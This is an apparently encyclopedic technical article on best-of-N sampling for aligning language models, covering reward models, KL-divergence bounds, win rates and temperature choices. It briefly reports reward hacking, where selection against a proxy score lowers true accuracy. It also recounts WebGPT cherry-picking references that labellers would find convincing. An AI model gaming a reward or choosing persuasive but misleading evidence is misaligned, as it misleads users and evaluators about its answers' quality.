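# Best-of-N sampling: aligning a language model by choosing among its own answers

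## What best-of-N selection is and where it is used

Best-of-N sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model produces N answers to the same prompt, a separate scoring model rates each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Researchers class the method as inference-time alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour when it answers. The main alternative is to train the model against the same scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for it. "Best-of-N" is less ambiguous than "rejection sampling", which in statistics means a procedure for drawing exact samples from a target distribution.

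### Drawing the answers

Best-of-N sampling depends on a language model being able to give different answers to the same prompt. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over answers y, usually written π(y|x). Each answer is a draw from this distribution, so two answers to the same prompt will usually differ. The model that generates the answers is the base model, which most papers call the reference policy.

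A sampling setting called temperature controls how much the draws differ. At temperature T, the sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and temperature 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the model produces its most probable token every time, so all N draws are the same answer and selection has no effect.

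### Scoring and choosing

The procedure has three steps.

1. Draw N answers to the prompt independently from the base model. Together they form the candidate pool.
2. Give each candidate a score with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, write the reward model's score as r̂(x, y), where the hat marks it as an estimate of some true reward r*(x, y). Best-of-N returns the yᵢ that maximises r̂(x, yᵢ). This takes only a few lines of code. An example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws 16 candidates at temperature 0.8, scores them in a loop and returns the top one. The method needs a lot of computation, though, because it runs the base model and the reward model N times for every question.

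Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and N is 4. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| "It depends on the egg." | −1.1 |
| "About six minutes." | 0.4 |
| "Six minutes from the boil, then straight into cold water so it stops cooking." | 1.6 |
| "Twelve minutes, then cold water." | −0.3 |

The user sees only the answer that mentions the cold water and the six minutes. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying all four by ten or adding a hundred to each would not change the result. Sriraman and Block therefore argue for judging a best-of-N reward model by how often it orders pairs of answers correctly, since its average numerical error can change without changing which answer the method returns.

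### Where the scores come from

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts tokens, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then train it on comparisons: people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

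P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. In the egg example, the two best candidates differ by 1.2 points, so the formula predicts that about 77% of comparisons would favour the longer one. A one-point difference gives 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score fits the data equally well, as Liu and colleagues point out. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. An answer about eggs and an answer about tax law may both score 1.6 without being equally good. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt, but it matters for some of the uses described below.

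### Why the score is only a proxy

Developers want true quality, such as a correct answer or one that people would prefer on careful reading. The reward model supplies a proxy score, which can differ from true quality in more than one place.

People misjudge answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned in *WebGPT* that their procedure encouraged their system, which answers questions with quotations from web pages, to cherry-pick references that labellers would find convincing. Careful judges also disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers on the project compared summaries and agreed with one another 73% of the time.

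The reward model then reproduces these judgements imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that people had edited to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which showed a bias towards length. In another test, they compared a post's title with the same title written twice, and the larger model scored the single title higher in only 58.4% of cases. This is probably because few labellers had ever faced such a choice. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of answers, and its scores outside that range are unreliable.

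An error of this kind may be rare among ordinary answers and still determine which answer the user sees. In the egg example, a fifth candidate might be a long, confident paragraph on how egg proteins set that ends by recommending ten minutes. If the reward model scores it at 1.9, the highest of the five, best-of-5 returns this bad answer, whereas best-of-4 would have returned a good one. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of getting a better answer, but also the chance of getting a bad one that the reward model mistakenly scores highest, which best-of-N then returns.

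*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports best-of-N runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the proxy score kept rising as N increased, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

### Learned scores and exact checks

The danger is much smaller when the score comes from an exact checker, such as a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the known correct result. If each draw has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.2 and ten draws, this is 89%, and the checker will find a passing draw if there is one. More candidates can then only help, apart from the extra compute they require.

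Sriraman and Block note that no such verification exists in the vast majority of real settings. A unit test can't determine whether a letter is tactful or a summary is fair. Checkers are also reliable only for what they check, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out. A pass-or-fail result also can't rank two programs that both pass. Developers of coding systems therefore often use tests to discard the failures and a learned model to rank the rest.

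### Measuring how far selection moves the answers

Selection leaves the base model alone but changes the distribution of answers that users receive. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take the answers that the new procedure gives, work out for each how much more probable it is under the new procedure than under the base model, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average. With π for the new distribution and π₀ for the base model's:

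KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the base model gives two answers equally often and selection shifts the split to 90 and 10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally gives a different figure.

KL divergence came into this field through training. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. One reason, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is that the penalty keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Best-of-N needs no explicit penalty because every answer it returns is sampled from the base model, and N limits how far selection can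 shift the distribution of answers away from that model's.

KL divergence does not measure whether the change was an improvement. Gao and colleagues observe that changes unrelated to the reward increase the divergence, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding few nats. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods.

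### Origins

Two OpenAI projects brought the method into the alignment of language models. Stiennon and colleagues, who were training models to summarise Reddit posts, used best-of-N mainly to test how well various automatic scores held up when summaries were optimised against them. They used each score to select summaries from pools of up to 2,048 candidates, then asked people to judge the results. One score was ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlaps in wording with a human-written summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by their reward models did, and at a clearly lower quality. They called best-of-N an inefficient way to optimise, but liked that it was simple and that rescaling a score made no difference to it. They also sent summaries selected by earlier reward models to their labellers and trained later reward models on the resulting comparisons,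 so that the training data included the sort of text that selection favours.

The following year, WebGPT used best-of-N to produce its answers. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, to search the web and write referenced answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and selected among 4, 16 or 64 answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 that they had tuned with human evaluations. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to answers written by the project's human demonstrators 56% of the time. Selection suited the task because the results of web searches are unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful.

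### Present use

Some products now let users request several attempts at the same task. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the documentation for the command-line version of its coding agent, describes an option to request between one and four "best-of-N runs" of a task in the cloud. The name is a little misleading because the user, rather than a reward model, looks through the solutions and picks one, according to the launch announcement quoted in a forum post entitled *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

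Automatic versions also exist, though companies say little about them. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. That could equally describe best-of-N, a majority vote, or a model that merges several drafts. OpenAI generally treats the plain model's safety results as a good guide to the Pro setting, but it tests Pro separately in certain cases where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks.

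When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it gave two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A single attempt solved 77.2% of them on average. For the second score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score to 82.0%, but the published results don't show how much of the gain came from the test filter and how much from the scoring model. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a similar gain for an open-source coding agent, from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% when a trained critic was used to choose among five.

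Developers also use selection to make training data. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring, and fine-tunes the model on those kept. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* keeps the best of 16 answers only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The missing zero point of Bradley-Terry scores does matter here, because using one threshold for all prompts assumes that scores for different prompts share a common scale, which pairwise comparisons alone do not guarantee.

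An exact check avoids that difficulty where the task allows it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for agents that act in the physical world, drew four chains of reasoning per question and required the final answer to pass the same check used in its reinforcement learning. *Marathoner* (2026) applied a stricter filter to long software tasks. It had a separate teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks, kept only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them. Strictly speaking, this is filtering rather than best-of-N selection, since it keeps every passing run without ranking them.

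## How the distribution of answers changes as N grows

Best-of-N sampling raises or lowers an answer's probability by an amount that depends on N and on how the answer's score compares with the scores of the model's other possible answers to the same prompt. The standard results on KL divergence and win rate follow from a short formula for this change.

### The rank of the winning answer

An answer's score rank, written u, is the share of the base model's answers to the prompt that score below it. An answer at rank 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would produce. We assume for now that scores are continuous, so two draws never tie. For every prompt and reward model, a single draw's rank is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because by definition a tenth of the draws fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks, another tenth in the next, and so on.

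The winner ranks below u only when all N candidates rank below u. Each does so with probability u, and the draws are independent, so the probability is uᴺ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

p(u) = N·uᴺ⁻¹

For N = 1, the density is 1 at every rank, so the answers follow the base model's distribution. For N = 4, the density is 0.5 at the median rank and 4 at the top, so selection makes a median answer half as common as it is under the base model and the best answers four times as common.

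The same density gives the average of any property after selection. Let Q(u) stand for the property's average among answers at rank u, such as their mean length or the share that are correct. Then

average after selection = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

Suppose that 20% of answers in the lower half of the ranks and 60% of those in the upper half contain a worked example. Without selection, 40% of answers contain one. With N = 4, the winner comes from the lower half only one time in sixteen, so the figure rises to 57.5%. It cannot pass 60% at any N, because that is the rate at the top ranks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Whether or Where?* to calculate the effect of selection at every N up to the size of a single scored pool.

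The reward model enters the formula only through the ranks, which is why rescaling its scores changes nothing.

As N grows, the density concentrates near rank 1. The selected answer comes from the top 1% of the base model's answers with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 4% at N = 4 but 47% at N = 64. Gui, Shao and colleagues point out that the usual tests of reward models average over all ranks. An error confined to the top percentile would barely affect the results of such a test, yet at N = 64 it could affect about half of the answers users receive.

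### How much more likely an answer can become

After selection, the probability of an answer y is its old probability multiplied by the density at its rank:

π_N(y) = π₀(y) · N·uᴺ⁻¹

Since u is at most 1, no answer becomes more than N times as likely. The same bound follows more simply from the fact that best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one. If the base model gives some dangerous instruction once in a million answers, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, even when the reward model ranks it above everything else. Training has no such limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that training can make extremely unlikely behaviour likely enough to occur in practice.

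Selection can make an answer rarer by far more than a factor of N. The multiplier on an answer's probability is below 1 for ranks under 0.63 when N = 4 and under 0.94 when N = 64. Best-of-64 therefore makes only about the top 6% of answers more common and makes the rest rarer, most of them by a large factor. For a median answer, the multiplier is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Real models choose from a countable set of texts, each with its own probability, and two draws can be identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact formula for this case. If F(y) is the share of the model's draws that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower, then

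π_N(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

provided that no two different answers have the same score. The winner scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ᴺ and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ᴺ, so the difference is the probability that the winner is y itself. The N-fold ceiling still holds. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive an equivalent formula and observe that the worst answer wins only if the model draws it N times in a row.

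### The KL formula and its correction

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the multiplier over the answers that selection returns. With continuous scores that logarithm is ln N + (N − 1)·ln u. Only ln u varies from answer to answer, and the averaging identity gives its mean:

∫₀¹ ln u · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du = −1/N

(Integration by parts reduces the left side to −∫₀¹ uᴺ⁻¹ du.) Putting this back in gives

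KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence would be ln N if every returned answer had become N times as likely. Most returned answers rank a little below the top, so their likelihood rises by less than a factor of N. The second term subtracts the difference, which is always less than one nat.

The formula doesn't depend on the prompt or the reward model, so researchers could place best-of-N on a KL axis without estimating anything. Many papers, including those of Stiennon and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the derivation, every draw has its own rank, but an answer that the model produces 30% of the time takes up 30% of the range of ranks. Choosing among draws within that range has no effect because they are all the same text, so the true KL divergence is smaller than the formula implies.

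In one example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the scorer rates one higher. Best-of-N returns the worse output only when all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ᴺ. From N = 4 to N = 64, the true divergence rises from 0.46 to 0.69 nats, while the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N rises from 0.64 to 3.17. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit.

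The formula is much more accurate for long open-ended answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is negligible for an essay that the model would almost never repeat word for word. The formula fails on prompts with few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at N of about 20 when they asked a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimator based on ε, the base model's probability for the selected answer. It agrees with the old formula when N times ε is small and levels off near ln(1/ε) when that product is large. Papers that used the old formula overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the base model, so any bias in their comparisons was against best-of-N.

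*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound without requiring every answer to have a unique score. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them. It also shows that the bound is exact when scores are continuous and each belongs to a single answer. Mroueh bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base model to best-of-N, by N − 1 − ln N, which is about 59 nats at N = 64. This bound is large because the base model often produces answers that selection almost never returns.

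### Win rate and expected score

If no scores tie, the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the base model with probability N/(N + 1). The fresh draw and the N candidates all come from the same distribution, so each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, and the fresh draw has it with probability 1/(N + 1). Ties lower the win rate. In the two-output example it never exceeds 0.75, because half of all fresh draws match the best output and a tie counts as half a win.

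The formula gives the win rate as judged by the scorer that made the selection. By that measure, best-of-64 should beat an unselected answer 98.5% of the time, but human judges in WebGPT preferred it only 68% of the time.

Expected score, unlike win rate, depends on the shape of the score distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of N draws is on average about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This formula is better at describing how fast the gain grows than at estimating its size. For N = 64 it gives 2.88, while the exact value is 2.34. The table uses exact values for the score gain and the continuous-score formulas for everything else.

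| N | KL divergence (nats) | Winners from the top 1% | Win rate against one fresh draw | Expected score gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.985 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 0.996 | 2.83 |

### Why each doubling buys less

Sessa and colleagues observe that applying best-of-N to the outputs of best-of-N is the same as running best-of-N². Similarly, doubling N is the same as running best-of-N twice and keeping the better of the two winners. If scores are normally distributed, the two winners' scores tend to be closer together as N grows, so choosing between them gains less. Going from one candidate to two raises the expected score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 32 to 64 raises it by 0.27 and requires 32 extra candidates instead of one.

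The gain from a single extra candidate shrinks faster still. A new draw changes the outcome only if it beats all N before it, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1), and even then the gain is only the difference between the new winner and the old one. Gui, Shao and colleagues express the change in any property's average as

∫₀¹ uᴺ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight uᴺ(1 − u) peaks close to rank 1 − 1/N, so the effect of an extra candidate depends mainly on how the property changes around that rank. For the win rate, the integral is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), so the fifth candidate adds 3.3 percentage points and the sixty-fifth adds about 0.02.

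Since uᴺ falls as N rises, each extra candidate adds less to the expected proxy score, whatever the distribution of scores. How much each doubling of N adds depends on the shape of the upper tail. If high scores thin out exponentially, which is more slowly than in a normal distribution, each doubling adds roughly the same amount. If scores have a ceiling, further doublings soon add almost nothing. True quality isn't guaranteed to rise with N, because its curve Q may turn down near the top.

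Meanwhile, the value of the KL formula rises by close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with every doubling of N. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 1.20 nats and raises the score by 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 64 to 256 adds 1.37 nats and raises it by 0.49. The divergence grows slowly, but Wahi warns against treating it as a constant. For a million candidates, the formula allows 12.8 nats.

### Best-of-N and exponential tilting

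Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise the average score minus β times the divergence. The ideal solution is exponential tilting:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Tilting multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any permitted KL divergence, the distribution with the highest expected score is unique and has this form. Tilting is therefore the standard for judging how much a method raises the expected score per nat of KL divergence. Nobody can compute the tilted distribution directly for a language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. Best-of-N avoids this sum because it needs only samples from the model.

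Best-of-N is also a tilt, but it uses the logarithm of the rank instead of the score. The multiplier N·uᴺ⁻¹ equals N·exp((N − 1)·ln u), so Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-N is the ideal solution to KL-regularised training with reward ln u and β set to 1/(N − 1). This reward distinguishes sharply between bad answers but hardly at all between good ones. Moving from rank 0.01 to rank 0.02 raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N more resistant to reward hacking than ordinary KL-regularised training.

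How close best-of-N comes to the optimum for raw scores depends on how those scores are distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that best-of-N and tilting coincide exactly only when the score is a linear function of ln u. The scores must then have a fixed maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, and there is no particular reason for a reward model to produce such scores.

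Mroueh proves that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the expected score by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. This explains the square-root curves that Gao and colleagues found experimentally for the proxy score. When scores are normal, tilting reaches this limit exactly, because it moves the bell curve upwards without changing its width. Best-of-64 gains 2.34 standard deviations on normal scores, while the limit at the same divergence is 2.52. For the four values of N in the table, best-of-N achieves between 91% and 94% of the limit. A base model whose scores have a heavier upper tail would raise the limit.

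The rule of thumb in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) is that, under some strong assumptions, best-of-N behaves like a tilt by the raw score. The strength of this tilt, 1/β, grows roughly as √(2 ln N) divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Making the tilt about 40% stronger therefore requires squaring N, for example from 16 to 256.

Best-of-N is even closer to optimal on win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence, which is a tilt by the rank u. At the same divergence as best-of-2, this distribution wins 67.6% of comparisons, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%. The gap is about 0.4 percentage points at N = 4 and too small to matter by N = 64.

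Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N approaches the ideal tilt as answers get longer, for a model that draws every token independently and a score that adds up token by token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results require N to grow exponentially with the length of the answer, so they have little bearing on the values of N in use. For selection to move a 500-token answer by a tenth of a nat per token, N has to be e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

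Two methods can also offer nearly the same trade-off while returning quite different answers. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-N and the win-rate optimum produce visibly different distributions over these outputs, yet their curves of win rate against KL divergence almost coincide. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues caution in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) that best-of-N's near-optimality applies only to the score used for selection.

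A method may use KL divergence efficiently but still need more candidates than an alternative with the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with a procedure that keeps drawing until an answer passes a fixed score threshold. If a share w of the base model's answers pass, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average, its KL divergence is ln(1/w) and its win rate against the base model is 1 − w/2. At the same divergence as best-of-4, its win rate is 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. With an average of four draws, its win rate rises to 87.5%, but its divergence is 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4.

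## Building the candidate pool: temperature, mixed temperatures and diversity

Developers choose the distribution of candidates, which the formulas for best-of-N take as given. The same model can produce 64 nearly identical answers or 64 very different ones, depending mainly on the sampling temperature. A good setting puts strong answers in the pool without adding many odd ones that the reward model might score too highly.

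### What near-duplicates cost

Suppose that at a low temperature the model gives one particular answer 90% of the time and something new on each of the other draws. A pool of 16 then contains 2.6 distinct answers on average, so the developer generates and scores 16 candidates but typically chooses among fewer than three different answers. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) compares this to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number.

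A pool needs competent candidates as well as varied ones. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) scores each answer on several components and counts two candidates as distinct when those scores differ. It counts a distinct candidate as competent if it earns at least half of the maximum overall score. The untrained base model had the most varied pools, with 4.04 distinct candidates, but only 0.88 competent ones, and its best-of-30 score was 0.423. After training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the pools had only 1.33 distinct candidates, but the score rose to 0.728. A training method designed to preserve variety did best, with 3.33 distinct candidates, 2.44 competent ones and a score of 0.832. Raising the temperature of the GRPO model did not close the gap.

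Evidence that low variety limits the benefit of a large N can be hard to interpret when the models compared start at different accuracies. Chung, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling*, compared a mathematics model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, which they expected to give less varied answers. Going from 2 samples to 256, with a majority vote choosing the answer, raised the original model's accuracy by 26.6 points from 39.2%, and the retrained model's by 15.6 points from 65.2%. In both cases, the extra samples removed about 44% of the errors the model made with 2 samples.

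### When a higher temperature helps

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that for a given prompt and temperature, proxy score and true quality both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρ·z standard deviations above average. For the winner of N draws, z averages c(N), the score gain tabulated earlier: 1.03 for N = 4 and 2.34 for N = 64. So

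expected quality of the winner = μ + ρ · σ · c(N)

where μ is the average quality of a single draw and σ is the spread of quality. The second term is the gain from selection.

Raising the temperature usually lowers μ, because more draws contain mistakes, and raises σ. In a hypothetical example, quality at a low temperature averages 6.0, with a spread of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, while quality at a high temperature averages 5.7, with a spread of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.5. With 4 candidates, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 6.31 at the low temperature and 6.21 at the high one. With 64, it is 6.70 at the low temperature and 6.87 at the high one. The high temperature becomes better at N = 10. The average falls by the same amount whatever N is, but the benefit of a wider spread grows with c(N), so larger pools justify higher temperatures.

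That conclusion depends on the scorer. If the correlation at the high temperature were 0.3 instead of 0.5, both settings would gain equally from selection and the high temperature would stay 0.3 points behind at every N. If the reward model's errors stayed the same size, a wider spread of quality would raise the correlation, because the errors would be smaller relative to the real differences. The correlation falls when the errors grow faster than the spread, which can happen when a high temperature produces kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. The calculation also assumes that the same correlation holds among the highest scores, where it is often weakest.

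The benefit of a higher temperature is easier to see with an exact checker. Suppose a higher temperature cuts the success rate per draw from 90% to 70% on an easy problem but raises it from 1% to 3% on a hard one. With one draw, the higher temperature is worse overall. With 64 draws, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, while the chance of solving the hard one rises from 47% to 86%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives essentially this explanation for why flatter distributions work better on harder problems and with larger N, and adds that performance worsens again if the temperature is too high.

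### Coverage and selected accuracy

Many studies of temperature measure coverage by reporting pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Pass@K equals the accuracy of best-of-K only if the selector always picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one.

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities at a range of temperatures and values of N, using Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. Pass@N kept rising with N, and the temperature that maximised it was higher for larger N. When a learned reward model chose the answer, lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy. At very low temperatures, accuracy improved as N grew. At other temperatures, it generally fell as N grew, and it fell faster at higher temperatures. Chow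 and colleagues think the reward model mistook some of the more random outputs for good answers.

In the experiments at temperature 1, Gemma 2B solved about 22% of the problems with a single draw. With 32 draws, the pool contained a correct answer for 60.0% of problems (pass@32), but the reward model chose a correct answer for only 26.8%. It therefore gained about 5 percentage points over a single draw, while a perfect selector would have gained about 38. A change of temperature that raised pass@32 further could easily have lowered the accuracy of the answers users received.

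### Mixing temperatures in one pool

The best temperature differs from prompt to prompt, and developers rarely know it in advance. They can draw some candidates at each of several temperatures and use the reward model to choose among all of them.

Suppose that nᵢ candidates come from temperature i, where the model's distribution over answers is qᵢ, and that the group sizes add up to N. Let Fᵢ(s) be the share of answers at temperature i that score below s. The winner scores below s only if every candidate does, which has probability

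F₁(s)^n₁ · F₂(s)^n₂ · …

For an answer y with score s, and assuming no ties, the density of the winner is

π_mix(y) = Σᵢ nᵢ · qᵢ(y) · Fᵢ(s)^(nᵢ−1) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ Fⱼ(s)^nⱼ

Each term covers the case in which y comes from temperature i. Any of the nᵢ candidates in that group could be y, and the other nᵢ − 1 and every candidate in the other groups must score lower. With one temperature, the formula reduces to the earlier N·uᴺ⁻¹ rule.

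Since no F exceeds 1, π_mix(y) is at most Σᵢ nᵢ·qᵢ(y) = N·q̄(y), where q̄ is the average of the distributions qᵢ, weighted by the number of candidates drawn at each temperature. Any answer is therefore at most N times as likely to be returned as it is under that average, but it can be more than N times as likely as under the base model at its ordinary temperature. Suppose the dangerous instruction that the base model gives once in a million answers appears once in ten thousand at temperature 1.5. If half of a pool of 64 is drawn at that temperature and half at the ordinary one, the limit on how often users receive the instruction rises from 64 to about 3,200 times in a million.

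Suppose that the language model gives only three of the earlier answers to the egg question: the plain "about six minutes", the better one with cold water, and the wrong paragraph, which the reward model scores highest. At a low temperature, the language model gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the better one 10% of the time, and never gives the wrong paragraph. At a high temperature, the shares are 65%, 30% and 5%.

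With four candidates from each temperature, the pool contains no wrong paragraph with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. All eight candidates are plain with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.65⁴, or 11.7%, so the better answer wins the remaining 70% or so of the time. The wrong paragraph wins whenever it appears, because nothing outscores it. This happens 18.5% of the time, close to the limit of 20%, which is 8 times its average rate of 2.5%.

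| Pool | Better answer is in the pool | Better answer returned | Wrong paragraph returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 low | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| 4 low, 4 high | 84% | 70% | 19% |
| 8 high | 94% | 63% | 34% |
| 32 low | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| 16 low, 16 high | over 99% | 44% | 56% |
| 32 high | over 99% | 19% | 81% |

The high temperature gives the best coverage at both sizes, but users receive the better answer most often from the mixed pool at N = 8 and from the low temperature at N = 32. The mixed pool does well at N = 8 because its high-temperature half often contains the better answer and produces the wrong paragraph less often than eight high-temperature draws would. At N = 32, the low-temperature pool almost always contains the better answer, so high-temperature candidates add little except errors.

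### KL divergence and importance weights

The KL formula ln N − (N − 1)/N measures how far selection moves the answers from the distribution that produced the candidates. If every candidate is sampled at temperature 0.5, the formula gives the divergence from the model at temperature 0.5 and leaves out the effect of changing the temperature, which can be much larger. Consider an answer of 100 tokens in which the model chooses between two options each time, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. The probability that it picks the likelier option every time is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at temperature 1 and about 0.2% at temperature 0.5, more than ten million times higher, before any selection takes place.

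For a mixed pool, the formula can fail even when measured from the average distribution q̄. Its derivation requires all N candidates to have the same distribution of ranks. Suppose that a pool contains one candidate from each of two settings, and that answers from one setting always outscore answers from the other. The winner then always comes from the better setting, and its divergence from q̄ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 0.19. The divergence from the original base model splits into two parts:

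KL(π_mix ‖ π₀) = KL(π_mix ‖ q̄) + average of ln( q̄(y)/π₀(y) ) over the returned answers

Only the part due to selection has an upper limit, ln N, so developers have to estimate the part due to temperature from the probabilities of the answers returned. This takes fairly little compute, because one pass of the model over an answer gives the token probabilities needed to calculate the answer's probability at every temperature.

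Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show that changing the temperature can act like changing the reward. They raise the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α, where α above 1 corresponds to a lower temperature. Optimising a reward with a KL penalty towards the resulting distribution gives the same result as keeping the original model in the penalty and adding (α − 1)·ln π₀(y) to the reward, where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y. Lowering the temperature therefore adds a preference for answers to which the original model already gives high probability. The equivalence is exact for whole answers but only approximate for ordinary temperature sampling, which rescales the probabilities at every token.

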